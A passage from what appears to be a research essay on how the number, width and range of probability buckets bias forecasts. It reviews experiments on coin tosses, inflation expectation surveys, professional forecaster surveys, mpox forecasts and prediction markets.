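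Both groups read the same school names, so forgetting about Harvard cannot explain why the students with two categories gave Wharton a higher probability. The number of categories is a much better explanation, since an equal split gives Wharton 17 percent when there are six categories and 50 percent when the other five are merged into one.

The gap is too large for the weighted-average model with a constant w. The equal shares differ by 33 points and the median answers by 30, so w would have to be about 90 percent. At that weight, even a student who was certain that Wharton would win would state only 55 percent in the two-category version. The medians come from two different groups, so they don't have to fit the model exactly, but the result is weak evidence that the pull toward equal shares gets stronger as the number of categories grows. That would matter a great deal for forecasts that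 use many tenfold buckets.

Fox and Clemen's most relevant finding for bucket design is that partition dependence also occurs with continuous variables, where the categories are ranges of numbers. With business schools or causes of death, researchers have to make sure that a finer list doesn't bring new possibilities to mind. Splitting a range of numbers adds no new outcomes, yet it still changed people's answers.

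In two of their five studies, the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject. Another of the studies tested top experts in decision analysis, the field that develops methods for eliciting probabilities. They showed the bias too, though the effect was typically smaller than for other people. People can also show the bias in a field where they have experience. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described patients to physicians and found that the physicians gave the possible diagnoses and outcomes a higher total probability when they judged them in smaller categories.

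*Between Ignorance and Truth* (See, Fox and Rottenstreich, 2006) examines what happens as people learn. The ignorance prior had more influence on participants who were less confident in what they had learned. This fits the idea that people start from equal shares and adjust.

The difference between knowing the subject and knowing about probability matters when forecasting very uncertain quantities. A question writer can recruit people who are good with probabilities. But she probably chose a logarithmic scale because nobody could say whether the answer was closer to a thousand or a billion, so even the leading specialists may know too little to move far from giving each bucket an equal probability.

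### Coin tosses under four layouts

Suleymanov's data on Berkeley students' coin-toss estimates came from the second of two experiments that Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) report in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*. The first involved 104 customers at a food court in Pittsburgh. Everyone estimated how often each result came up in a million computer-generated sets of ten tosses, and everyone answered under all four layouts. The table shows the mean probabilities for exactly five heads, whose true probability is 24.6 percent:

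| Buckets | Equal share | Food court | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (one for each number of heads) | 9% | 20% | 28% |
| 5 (0–3, 4, 5, 6, 7–10) | 20% | 28% | 32% |
| 3 (0–4, 5, 6–10) | 33% | 36% | 33% |
| 2 (five heads or not) | 50% | 39% | 34% |

As the number of buckets fell from eleven to two, the answer nearly doubled at the food court but rose by only six points among the students. Benjamin and colleagues had not expected such a strong effect, since people were answering repetitive questions about objective probabilities and had a small financial incentive to be accurate.

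The layout of the buckets can even reverse a conclusion about human judgment. Earlier researchers had found that people overestimate the chance of extreme results in ten coin tosses, such as nine heads. Benjamin and colleagues could make people underestimate it instead by changing the buckets. After allowing for the layout, they judged people's beliefs about ten tosses to be reasonably accurate. A fat upper tail in a logarithmic forecast may also be a product of the layout, because separate buckets for extreme values would tend to produce one.

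The figures also allow a rough check on whether the pull grows with the number of buckets. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a theory in which people judge probabilities from a limited number of mental samples, gives every listed possibility the same prior weight before the sampling starts. In a simple version,

stated probability = (q + a) / (1 + na)

where q is the share of the samples that support a bucket, n is the number of buckets and a is the head start that each bucket gets, measured relative to the total number of samples. The head starts add up to na, so the weight on equal shares is na/(1 + na). This increases with n, whereas in the weighted-average model the weight is always w.

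Both formulas can be fitted to the answers with eleven and two buckets, then tested on the answers with five and three. At the food court, the answers with five and three buckets were 28 and 36 percent. The head-start formula predicts 30 and 35, and the weighted average predicts 25 and 31. For the students, the answers were 32 and 33 percent. The head-start formula predicts the same figures, and the weighted average predicts 30 and 32. The head-start formula can also produce the two Wharton medians, but the weighted average can't.

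This check covers only one result, five heads, and uses group averages. The head start would leave the ratio between two unsplit buckets unchanged, so it doesn't explain why the students' preference for five heads over four was stronger with five buckets than with eleven. But it could explain the effect of knowledge, because people with more evidence in mind have more samples, which makes *a* smaller. The fitted *a* is about 0.13 for the food court group and 0.025 for the students, a fivefold difference, although the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

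For a thousand tosses, Benjamin and colleagues tried five buckets that were close to equally likely:

| Number of heads | True probability | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–487 | 21.5% | 26% |
| 488–496 | 20% | 12.5% |
| 497–503 | 18% | 21% |
| 504–512 | 20% | 13.5% |
| 513–1,000 | 21.5% | 27% |

The true probabilities here are almost equal, so a pull towards equal probabilities would hardly distort an accurate belief, and the errors must come from somewhere else. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that people really do overestimate the probability of both extreme results and near-perfect balance in large samples. The end buckets each cover 488 values, while the middle one covers seven. Someone who spread probability evenly over the natural scale would have given nearly half to each end bucket. The participants didn't do this, which is weak evidence that people filling in logarithmic buckets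 won't simply assign probability in proportion to width either.

### Why the answers move

Forgetting explains part of the fault-tree results. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees?*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) separately observed which causes of a fault people could think of and how they sorted ambiguous causes into branches. They also varied how believable the cover story was. They identified biased availability, the failure to think of causes that aren't on the tree, as a broad threat to such estimates, which ambiguity made worse in some cases. Fox and Clemen argue that availability, ambiguity and a wish to give the experimenter the expected answer can't fully account for partition dependence. The Wharton and coin results support them. Forgetting can't explain the coin results, because people already know that ten tosses can produce four heads.

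Listing examples of a category can also lower the probability people give it. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking*, found that people gave 55 percent to death from "any disease" but 40 percent to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease". They suggest that the unusual examples drew attention away from more typical diseases. Both versions had the same number of categories, so a pull towards equal shares would not explain the difference. This effect complicates the use of verbal categories, but it is probably a small problem for buckets labelled only with numbers.

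A more serious alternative explanation is that people treat the categories as information. A forecaster might reason that the question writer knows something about the subject and would not have included buckets with no realistic chance. Letting the buckets influence the forecast would then be sensible rather than a bias. Participants in the coin experiment had little reason to make this inference, because they knew how the results were produced and saw the same outcomes divided in four ways.

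*Partition Dependence in Financial Aid Distribution to Income Categories* (Xing et al., 2020) reports similar evidence about money. Graduate students divided hypothetical financial aid among income brackets. One group saw five brackets below $75,000 and one above, while another saw one below and five above. According to Williams (2020), the brackets heavily influenced even people who tried to give according to need. The effect remained strong when Xing and colleagues stressed that the brackets were arbitrary and showed participants both versions. However, equal shares can seem fair when people are handing out money, so this evidence applies only loosely to probabilities.

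Inference from the buckets could still matter more in real forecasts than in these experiments. A reader who sees a bucket for "1 billion to 10 billion" infections can infer that somebody considered that outcome worth listing. If the question writer is an epidemiologist, the reader may be right to treat that as evidence. None of the experiments rules out such an effect when an expert chooses the range for an unfamiliar quantity.

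Stating a range of probabilities, as Walley proposed, doesn't remove the effect in practice. Smithson and Segale's *Partition Priming in Judgments of Imprecise Probabilities* reports two studies in which people's lower and upper probabilities also depended on the partition.

### From these experiments to tenfold buckets

The fitted head starts give a rough idea of what could happen on a logarithmic scale. Take the earlier forecaster, who believes there is a 10 percent chance of a number above 10,000 and has two buckets below that point. The question writer divides the range above 10,000 into one, four or seven buckets:

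| Buckets above 10,000 | Stated chance, students' head start | Stated chance, food court's head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 17% |
| 4 | 17% | 35% |
| 7 | 22% | 47% |

With an eighth bucket, the food court's head start would raise the stated chance of exceeding 10,000 to just over 50 percent, which would move the forecast's median above 10,000. The weighted-average model limits how far the median can rise only if w stays constant. If the pull grows with the number of buckets, as the Wharton and coin results suggest, the median could rise past that limit.

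These numbers aren't reliable estimates for real forecasters. Coin tossers chose among outcomes that were all possible, but a long logarithmic scale often includes buckets that forecasters consider absurd, and they may enter zero for those. The head start could also be smaller for people who spend hours on a question, or larger for people who know almost nothing about it. Many expert forecasts now come from online forms or workbooks, which introduce other distortions. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, had to model the influence of people's previous answers as well as the influence of the partition.

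Researchers could easily test the effect of bucket width directly by randomly assigning forecasters to threefold, tenfold or hundredfold buckets over the same range and comparing the total probability above a fixed value. Another group could get the tenfold buckets with two extra orders of magnitude at the top, to separate the effect of splitting a range from that of extending it. The experiments so far make it likely that finer buckets would raise the total probability for the part of the range they divide, but they don't show by how much, or whether experts would give substantial probability to the extra orders of magnitude.

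## Experiments that move the scale or supply an anchor

A scale's range and the width of its buckets both affect people's answers. In *Response Scales* (1985), Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. One group chose from six options that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". Another group's options ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". About 16 percent of the first group reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with about 38 percent of the second.

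Viewers who didn't know how much they watched may have assumed that the middle of the scale described a typical person. But moving the scale also raised the number of answer options above two and a half hours from one to five, so partition dependence could explain part of the result. Most experiments that move a scale have this problem.

The best data on moving the scale come from inflation forecasts, which people give on ordinary rather than logarithmic scales. In most of the experiments on quantities that span many orders of magnitude, people gave single numbers, not probabilities for logarithmic buckets.

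### Thirteen scales for one inflation question

In *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023) extended the television experiment to probability forecasts. In December 2021, when US inflation was about 7 percent, they asked 1,301 Americans how likely various rates of inflation were over the next 12 months. Each person saw one of 13 scales, and about 100 people per scale remained after exclusions.

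The original scale came from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Survey of Consumer Expectations. It has ten buckets, with edges at 0, 2, 4, 8 and 12 percent inflation and the same edges for deflation (falling prices). The buckets at both ends are open-ended. The buckets already widen away from zero, and the edges at 2, 4 and 8 double as they would on a logarithmic scale. However, the edge at 12 breaks the pattern, and a true logarithmic scale can't include zero or negative values.

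Four of the other scales added or subtracted a constant from every edge. The means below come from curves that Becker and colleagues fitted to each person's answers:

| Edges moved by | Closed buckets cover | Buckets for deflation | Stated chance of deflation | Mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12 points | −24% to 0% | 9 of 10 | 36% | −0.32% |
| −4 points | −16% to 8% | 7 of 10 | 18% | 4.31% |
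| Not moved | −12% to 12% | 5 of 10 | 9% | 5.56% |
| +4 points | −8% to 16% | 3 of 10 | 6% | 6.59% |
| +12 points | 0% to 24% | 1 of 10 | 3% | 8.15% |

The mean of −0.32 percent exaggerates the effect. On the lowest scale, every positive rate of inflation fell in a single open bucket, "more than 0 percent". Becker and colleagues assumed that an open bucket was twice as wide as its neighbour, so they treated this one as 0 to 8 percent. They calculated that someone whose belief was centred on 8 percent inflation would appear to expect about 4 percent on this scale, even if she reported her belief perfectly.

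The probability people gave to deflation still rose from 9 to 36 percent, and this measure doesn't depend on how an analyst closes the top bucket. Nineteen of the 99 people who saw the lowest scale put all their probability in one bucket, compared with one person on the original scale. Many of the other 80 evidently gave a lot of probability to deflation while prices were rising fast.

The number of deflation buckets changes by two from each row to the next, so a constant pull towards equal shares would change the stated chance by the same amount each time. But the stated chance changed by 3 points between the two highest scales and by 17 points between the two lowest. The weighted-average model therefore can't explain the whole effect if its weight is constant.

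Four more scales multiplied every edge by a constant, which kept the number of buckets and their relative widths the same. The spread in this table is the average standard deviation of a person's forecast, in percentage points:

| Edges multiplied by | Highest edge | Mean forecast | Average spread | Average number of buckets used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3% | 2.61% | 1.07 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 4.55% | 1.84 | 6.8 |
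| 1 | 12% | 5.56% | 3.08 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 24% | 6.23% | 6.08 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 48% | 10.98% | 8.85 | 6.4 |

Doubling the width of the scale almost exactly doubled the spread. The working paper reports the spread on the widest scale as 9.83 in its text but 8.85 in its table. The figures from the simpler midpoint method have no such discrepancy, and they also show the spread nearly tripling, from 3.81 to 11.09.

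Wider buckets can increase the measured spread even when beliefs stay the same, because the analyst knows less about where the probability lies within each bucket. Becker and colleagues calculated this effect for six bell-shaped beliefs and found that doubling the scale raised the measured spread by at most 30 percent. Most of the observed doubling in spread therefore came from changes in people's answers.

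The last column suggests why. Someone who thinks inflation will be between 0 and 8 percent needs three buckets on the original scale, two on the doubled scale and one on the widest, but people used about six buckets on every scale. On the widest scale, 38 of 99 people gave some probability to every bucket, including the one for prices falling by 48 percent or more within a year.

Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024), in *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*, found similar behaviour in a larger survey of American households that used the original buckets. About 30 percent of respondents gave some probability to all ten buckets. Yet when the same people made up their own low, medium and high scenarios for inflation, almost none of them mentioned deflation. Many people therefore assign some probability to outcomes they would never have thought of themselves, which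 matters for logarithmic scales with several remote buckets at the top.

*Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (Resin, Wolffram and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the American data by comparing whole distributions and separating changes in location from changes in spread. The results matched what Becker and colleagues had predicted before the experiment. The narrow scales also moved answers downwards, because they cut off high inflation.

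### Split buckets, later answers and knowledge

The remaining four scales kept the outer edges at −12 and 12 percent but split or merged buckets near the centre:

| Total buckets | Range compared | Original scale | Changed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | −2% to 2% | 13% | 20% |
| 12 | −2% to 2% | 13% | 17% |
| 8 | −4% to 4% | 34% | 27% |
| 6 | −8% to 8% | 68% | 59% |

In every comparison, people gave a range more probability when it contained more buckets, though with 12 buckets the difference was only marginally significant. The 12-bucket scale had four buckets between −2 and 2 percent instead of two, which raised the equal share for that range from 20 to 33 percent. The stated probability rose by 4.3 points, which implies a weight of about 32 percent on equal shares. The same calculation gives 53 percent for the eight-bucket scale and 36 percent for the six-bucket scale. These weights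 are fairly high compared with the 4 to 47 percent that Ding and Feldman's replication implied, perhaps because people had to fill in visible buckets.

The average forecast stayed between 5.4 and 5.6 percent on all four scales, so an analyst who looked only at the mean would have missed the change. Becker and colleagues warn that narrow buckets near zero can make the public seem more confident of low inflation than it is.

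People also used more buckets when they were offered more, from 4.3 out of six to 8.6 out of fourteen, or between 62 and 71 percent of those available. If forecasters did the same on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold bucket added at the top would widen their forecasts by more than half an order of magnitude. This is a guess, because the experiment did not test adding buckets at the ends of a scale.

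After the bucket question, everyone said whether they expected inflation or deflation and then gave a single best estimate. Moving the scale up or down had no statistically significant effect on either answer. This suggests people's beliefs hadn't changed and the scale affected only how they reported them in the buckets.

The median best estimate rose with the width of the scale, from 4.4 percent after the narrowest to 6 percent after the original and 7 percent after the widest. Averages that exclude extreme answers rose from 4.5 to 9.6 percent. Becker and colleagues don't report a significance test for these differences, but they are large enough to suggest that a scale can anchor answers to later questions.

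The researchers expected the scale to have less effect on people who knew more about money and monetary policy, but they found little evidence of this. Scores on a short financial literacy test made a significant difference on two of the four stretched scales and on none of the other scales. People who knew the Federal Reserve's inflation target were more confident in their answers, but knowing it did little to reduce the scale's effect.

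The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, repeated part of the experiment in June 2022, when German inflation was also about 7 percent. It divided 4,094 people among the original scale, a scale moved up by 4 points and a scale with 14 buckets. The higher scale raised the mean forecast from 6.6 to 7.2 percent and lowered the probability people gave to deflation from 7.1 to 3.7 percent. Splitting the central buckets raised the probability they gave to inflation between −2 and 2 percent from 5.7 to 8.8 percent, almost the same proportional increase as in the United States. With more than 1,300 people per scale, these results are much more precise than the American ones.

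### Professional forecasters

Professional forecasters also adjust too little when bucket widths change. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters collects bucket probabilities from economists at banks, forecasting firms and universities. At the start of 2014, it narrowed its inflation buckets from one percentage point to half a point. A forecaster who had been using four buckets would have needed about eight to express the same belief. Glas and Hartmann (2022), in *Uncertainty measures from partially rounded probabilistic forecast surveys*, found that the average number of buckets used rose only from four to five.

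Measured uncertainty about inflation therefore fell sharply. This is the break that Vansteenberghe warned readers not to attribute to the Federal Reserve's inflation objective. To check whether the fall reflected a calmer economy, Knüppel and Pavlova (2026), in *Survey Design and Professional Forecasters*, looked at two other measures of inflation in the same survey, whose buckets hadn't changed. Uncertainty about both stayed fairly stable around 2014. Since the same panel of forecasters answered all the questions, narrower buckets are by far the most likely explanation for the fall.

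The survey has also used a scale that widens from the centre. In the second quarter of 2020, as the pandemic began, it introduced buckets for economic growth that were 1 point wide in the middle, 1.5 points on either side and up to 6 points further out. Knüppel and Pavlova show that measured uncertainty about growth rose strongly then. This case is much harder to interpret because lockdowns had also made growth far less predictable.

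Bucket width also affects judgments about whether forecasters are overconfident. Researchers often compare the variance implied by a forecaster's probabilities with the squared errors of her forecasts. By this measure, forecasters in the European Central Bank's survey looked much more overconfident than those in the American survey, but their buckets were usually half as wide and they used about as many of them.

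Glas and Hartmann first merged the European buckets in pairs, assuming that forecasters had a fixed belief and would have reported it accurately on any scale. This closed only part of the gap between the two surveys. They then doubled the width of every European bucket but kept the stated probabilities the same, assuming that forecasters would have filled in the same number of buckets whatever their width. This made the two surveys look fairly similar, so much of the apparent difference in overconfidence may have come from the survey forms.

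If forecasters filled in five logarithmic buckets whatever their width, their forecasts would cover about 2.4 orders of magnitude with threefold buckets, five with tenfold buckets and ten with hundredfold buckets. Professional forecasters of a highly uncertain quantity might adjust to the width, because hundredfold buckets would look far too wide to anyone with a rough idea of the answer, but nobody in these surveys faced such a choice.

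Rounding creates a separate problem. In both surveys, between 74 and 79 percent of forecasts consisted mostly of multiples of five. Glas and Hartmann found that forecasters who rounded used about four fewer buckets on average and reported smaller variances, although their average forecasts were about as accurate as those of forecasters who didn't round. The forecasters who didn't round may have relied more on formal models.

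Rounding probabilities to the nearest 5 percent changes the mean of an inflation forecast little, but it can change the mean of a forecast with logarithmic buckets a lot. The forecaster in the opening example gave about 2 percent to values above 1 million, and that bucket contributed 62 percent of her mean of 142,000. If she rounded the 2 percent down to zero and scaled her other probabilities to match, her mean would fall to about 55,000. Rounding it up to 5 percent would raise her mean to about 245,000.

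### Why people follow the scale

Some of the effect may come from a preference for the middle. Psychologists call this central tendency bias, and they have found it in judgments of length, weight, loudness and time. *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation* (Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues, 2020) found it in stated probabilities even though people knew the correct answer.

In an experiment in Jena, Germany, 379 people bid in an auction against an opponent whose bid was a random number. They knew that each number in a given range, usually 1 to 100, was equally likely, and had to answer questions about this correctly before continuing. They then divided 100 percent among five equal buckets for the opponent's bid and were paid for accuracy. The right answer was 20 percent in each bucket, but 73 percent of people gave something else. The averages from lowest to highest bucket were 14, 23,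 28, 21 and 14 percent.

A pull towards equal probabilities can't explain this result, because it would have left the right answer unchanged. Crosetto and colleagues also found no sign that people had misunderstood the random draw or were using their answers to hedge against losing the auction. They couldn't rule out that the middle of five buckets simply stood out, but they note that average answers in a similar experiment with 20 buckets peaked at the tenth.

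On a logarithmic scale, the middle is the geometric midpoint of the two ends, so it moves up whenever the question writer raises the top edge. A preference for the middle would therefore pull forecasts towards a number the question writer chose, perhaps unintentionally, and would also make the forecasts narrower. In the auction experiment, the standard deviation of the averaged probabilities was about 12 percent smaller than that of an even distribution.

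These biases can work in opposite directions. A pull towards equal shares makes the stated forecast too wide when the forecaster is confident that the answer lies in one of the middle buckets. If the forecaster has no idea where the answer lies, equal shares would be accurate, and a preference for the middle makes the forecast too narrow. An analyst who sees only the stated probabilities can't easily tell which has happened.

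Becker and colleagues also consider a rational explanation, in which people treat the scale as a hint that the most plausible rates are in the middle. As support, they point out that the mean forecast changed by 5.9 points when the scale moved down by 12 points, but by only 2.6 when it moved up by 12. A simple bias should work equally in both directions, but someone who already expects inflation would interpret the two scales differently. However, the open top bucket exaggerated the downward change, which weakens the comparison.

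If people mainly treated the scale as a hint about inflation, it should have had a larger effect in Germany than in the United States. The German respondents were answering a central bank, whose choice of scale ought to be a better guide to inflation than that of the Heidelberg University researchers who surveyed the Americans. Moving the scale up by 4 points raised the mean forecast by 0.6 points in Germany and by 1.0 in the United States. It reduced the chance respondents gave to deflation by 48 percent in Germany and by 37 percent in the United States, so neither country shows a consistently larger effect. The comparison is rough, because the two populations may differ in other ways, such as how firmly they believed that high inflation would continue.

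Anyone who learned something about inflation from the scale should also have used that information in the best estimate they gave next. Those estimates didn't change significantly when the scale moved, which counts against the rational explanation, but they seemed to rise when the scale was stretched. Probably some people take the scale as a hint and others spread their answers over whatever buckets they are given.

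### Anchors and very large ranges

A scale's upper limit can influence even a single-number answer. YouGov, a polling company, published an experiment in which Americans used a slider to say how much they would need to be paid to make a video about their political beliefs. The slider's maximum was randomly set to $50, $100 or $200. Across 2,300 responses, the average was about $36 with the $50 limit and $125 with the $200 limit.

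The lower maximum must have kept some people from choosing a larger amount. But YouGov argues that if this were the whole explanation, far more people would have chosen the maximum, and the average on the shortest slider would have been much closer to $50. Many people seem to have picked a position on the slider instead of an amount. People may do this more easily with a hypothetical payment, which has no correct answer, than with a forecast.

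*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978) is the best-known test of anchoring over several orders of magnitude. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many Americans died each year from each of about 40 causes, from botulism to heart disease. They told some people that motor vehicle accidents killed about 50,000 a year and others that electrocution killed about 1,000. People given the smaller number generally gave lower estimates for the other causes. The difference was much smaller than the fiftyfold gap between the anchors, but it could still be large compared with the biases researchers usually worry about in surveys.

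Both anchors were true, so it made sense to use them. Someone who has no idea whether tornadoes kill dozens or thousands of people a year can learn something from the figure for electrocution. But the two groups still ended up with systematically different estimates. The latest case count in a question's background note can influence a forecaster in much the same way.

People in the study also overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. Their answers therefore covered fewer orders of magnitude than the true figures, much as we would expect if people preferred the middle of a logarithmic scale.

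Surveys of household wealth supply an anchor through the first value they ask about. Many people don't know how much they have in savings or refuse to say. Interviewers then ask whether the amount is above some value, and follow up with a higher or lower value depending on the reply, until they have placed the amount in a bracket. In *Anchoring and Acquiescence Bias in Measuring Assets in Household Surveys* (1999), Michael Hurd found that higher starting values led to higher estimates of wealth.

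Hurd's title names two possible reasons, anchoring and acquiescence. People who are unsure may use the first amount as an anchor. Some people also tend to say yes when they don't know, which puts them above whatever value the interviewer mentions first. When brackets are wide, one mistaken yes can multiply a household's recorded wealth several times. Forecasts could be biased in the same way if forecasters are first asked whether a quantity will exceed a million, then asked about higher or lower amounts.

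### Whether exponential spacing removes the range effect

*Estimating Large Numbers* (2013), by Landy, Silbert and Goldin, suggests that most people don't naturally think about large quantities in ratios. This weakens one reason to think that scales with exponentially growing steps might reduce these problems. The researchers asked American adults to place numbers on a line, for example one running from a thousand to a billion. About half placed them in proportion to their size, so a million went very close to the left end. Nearly all the rest put a million about halfway along, as if "thousand", "million" and "billion" were equally spaced, but placed numbers linearly within each half.

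People in the second group place a million correctly for a logarithmic scale but misplace most other numbers. They would put 500 million about three-quarters of the way along the line. On a logarithmic axis, that position means about 32 million, roughly one-sixteenth of what they intended. People who place numbers in proportion would put 500 million in the middle, which is 1 million on the logarithmic axis. Buckets with written edges probably prevent most of these mistakes, because forecasters can read the numbers. The mistakes are more likely with a slider or a curve on a sparsely labelled axis.

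Economists have tested exponential spacing most directly with payment cards. A payment card lists amounts of money, and people mark the most they would pay for something without a market price, such as cleaner air. Rowe, Schulze and Breffle used exponentially spaced amounts in *A Test for Payment Card Biases* (1996). They found that neither the range of amounts nor the middle amount affected people's answers, as long as the card didn't cut off high values.

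Later work contradicts this. Whynes, Wolstenholme and Frew reported in *Evidence of Range Bias in Contingent Valuation Payment Scales* (2004) that people who saw a longer scale stated higher values. The studies asked different people about different goods, so their results may differ for reasons other than spacing. People with a firm idea of what something is worth to them can find that amount on any card that includes it, but others may look to the card for guidance.

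The inflation experiment provides some indirect evidence against exponential spacing as a cure. Multiplying every edge by a constant stretches an ordinary scale, but it shifts a logarithmic one without changing its width. In the widest version of the scale, the original edges on the inflation side, at 2, 4, 8 and 12 percent, became 8, 16, 32 and 48 percent. Most people's probability lay on that side, so for them the experiment was much like shifting a logarithmic scale up by a factor of four.

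Measured in orders of magnitude, their mean forecast moved about half as far as the bucket edges. Between the narrowest and widest versions, the edges grew by a factor of 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) and the mean forecast by a factor of 4.2 (0.6 orders of magnitude). Without the narrowest version, which put all inflation above 3 percent in one open-ended bucket, the edges grew by a factor of 8 and the mean forecast by a factor of 2.4. If forecasters of an epidemic responded in the same proportion, moving all the buckets up by one order of magnitude would multiply their mean forecast by about 2.7 to 3.3. The effect may be smaller for people who know the subject well. The inflation scale also had buckets for deflation, so it is only partly comparable with a logarithmic scale.

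The payment-card and inflation results could both be right because the tasks differ. Someone choosing one amount from a card can ignore the rest, but someone filling in buckets has to decide how much probability to give each one. Exponential spacing may therefore protect single estimates better than whole distributions.

Even the favourable result of Rowe and colleagues held only when the card went high enough. A researcher can roughly estimate what people might pay for cleaner air by running a small survey with no upper limit, but a question writer who doesn't know whether an epidemic will infect thousands or billions can't check in advance that the top edge is high enough. Raising it to be safe adds buckets for very high values, and the inflation surveys suggest that many people will put some probability in them.

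## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

People who use forecasting sites choose their own questions, can follow the news for weeks and receive a score at the end. A question's scale might therefore affect them less than it affects people answering a survey. The 2022 mpox outbreak offers a partial test, because Metaculus put some questions about it on a logarithmic axis and others on a linear one.

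*Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,275 forecasts that 442 people made on six questions between 19 May and 31 July 2022. Three questions used logarithmic axes and asked for the total number of cases in Europe, the United States and Canada by 1 July. Two used the natural scale and asked how many countries and how many US states would report a case. The last asked whether the World Health Organization would declare an international emergency.

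### The mpox forecasts

Forecasters on Metaculus drew bell-shaped curves (logistic distributions) by moving sliders for the centre and width, and they could combine up to five. The table shows three of these curves that look symmetrical on a logarithmic axis, all with a median of 300 cases. The calculations ignore the ends of the axis.

| Middle 80% of the forecast | Peak, in cases | Mean, in cases |
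|---|---|---|
| 173 to 520 | 264 | 333 |
| 100 to 900 | 173 | 471 |
| 58 to 1,560 | 70 | 1,000 |

In the second row, 100 and 900 are equally far from 300 on the axis, but the range from 300 to 900 covers three times as many cases as the range from 100 to 300. As in the opening example, this puts the peak below the median and the mean above it.

McAndrew and colleagues found that the skew on the logarithmic questions grew with the time left until the deadline. Forecasters were less certain about more distant outcomes, so they drew wider curves, and wider curves on a logarithmic axis are more skewed. The natural-scale forecasts had little skew at any horizon, because widening a symmetrical curve on a natural axis stretches both sides by the same number of cases.

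Some of the skew on the logarithmic questions was reasonable. Small differences in an outbreak's weekly growth rate compound over time, so a forecaster who is unsure of the rate should have a skewed forecast of the total, especially at longer horizons. The lower tail was less reasonable, since a running total can't fall unless officials revise it. One week before the deadline, Canada had reported 260 cases, yet the crowd gave a 10% chance to a total of 38 or fewer. McAndrew and colleagues think revisions or reporting delays probably can't explain a gap that large.

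A symmetrical curve makes this mistake hard to avoid. Suppose a forecaster expects about 300 cases and wants to leave a 10 percent chance of more than 900. Her curve will also give a 10 percent chance of fewer than 100, and it will put 43 percent of her probability below the 260 cases already reported. Metaculus did not let forecasters assign zero probability to any part of the range. One forecaster complained at the time, "About 35% of the community weight is on impossible numbers". On a form with buckets, people could have entered zero for "fewer than 100", so the curve may have contributed to the mistake as much as the scale did.

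The crowd's median moved closer to the truth as the deadline approached, but its range stayed wide on the logarithmic questions. On the natural scale, forecasts tended to narrow. McAndrew and colleagues consider the logarithmic axis the most likely reason. Out-of-date forecasts could also be a reason, because the combined forecast weighted all individual forecasts equally and people typically made their last one only a week after their first. On the question about countries, which used the natural scale, they kept updating for about six weeks. The question about the emergency declaration had no numerical axis, yet its spread of answers also barely changed in the final three weeks, staying at roughly 15 to 70 percent.

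The wide forecasts still scored well. McAndrew and colleagues compared the crowd with three simple models, in which the total stayed near its latest value, followed a straight line or doubled at regular intervals. They mainly used the weighted interval score, which rewards narrow forecasts but penalises those that miss the answer. The crowd beat all three models when forecasting two to eight weeks ahead. At one week, only the no-change model beat the crowd.

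Compared with the no-change model, the crowd tended to do better on the logarithmic questions than on the natural-scale ones, especially two and three weeks ahead. Most people had underestimated the outbreak, but the long upper tails of their forecasts gave the actual outcomes some probability. McAndrew and colleagues say the extra uncertainty "saved" these forecasts but may have misrepresented what people meant.

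The evidence for this advantage is weak. After allowing for the horizon, the difference in scores was −0.21 in favour of the logarithmic scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.48 to 0.08. The questions also differed in more than their scale. All three logarithmic questions were about case totals, which can grow exponentially, while the number of affected states can't exceed the number of states. A model that assumes no change is probably easier to beat on questions about case totals.

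Forecasters may have anchored on the latest case count. On the three case questions, the correlation between the latest count and the peak of a person's forecast was 0.72 to 0.76 within three weeks of the deadline, and 0.34 to 0.43 four to six weeks before it. A forecaster who updated sensibly would also have moved her forecast as cases rose, so this doesn't prove that people relied on the count too much.

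Question writers at Metaculus chose the scales instead of assigning them at random, and there were only five numerical questions. McAndrew and colleagues say they can't tell whether forecasters misunderstood the logarithmic axis. They call for a randomised experiment that poses the same questions on both scales. They also suggest letting forecasters choose the range of possible values before they draw a curve.

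### Splitting ranges in experimental markets

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount if a stated outcome happens. If a contract pays $1 and costs 35 cents, analysts usually read the price as a 35 percent chance. Many contracts cover numerical ranges. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would tweet in a week, where the leading range was 140 to 164 tweets. If traders overpaid for a range just because it had its own contract, others could profit by selling it to them. Markets should therefore resist partition dependence better than individuals do.

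Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) tested this in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, using two experiments and two sets of market data, none of which involved tenfold ranges. The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters, gives the main figures in an article with the same title. In the laboratory, 192 people traded contracts on financial, sports and weather results. The researchers divided the possible values of each result into four ranges, then merged the two lowest for one group of traders and the two highest for the other.

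One set of contracts covered the temperature in Münster, Germany. Traders given two ranges for the higher temperatures priced 20 to 23.9°C at 35.4 percent and anything warmer at 49.6 percent, a total of 85 percent. Traders given a single range above 20°C priced it at 70.7 percent.

Each group had three contracts, so equal shares would give the warmer temperatures 67 percent when they were split and 33 percent when they were merged. Dividing the observed gap by this 33-point difference gives the implied weight on equal shares, as in the earlier experiments:

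| Subject | Extra price when split | Implied weight on equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 26.7 points | 80% |
| Sports | 22.9 points | 69% |
| Weather | 14.9 points | 45% |

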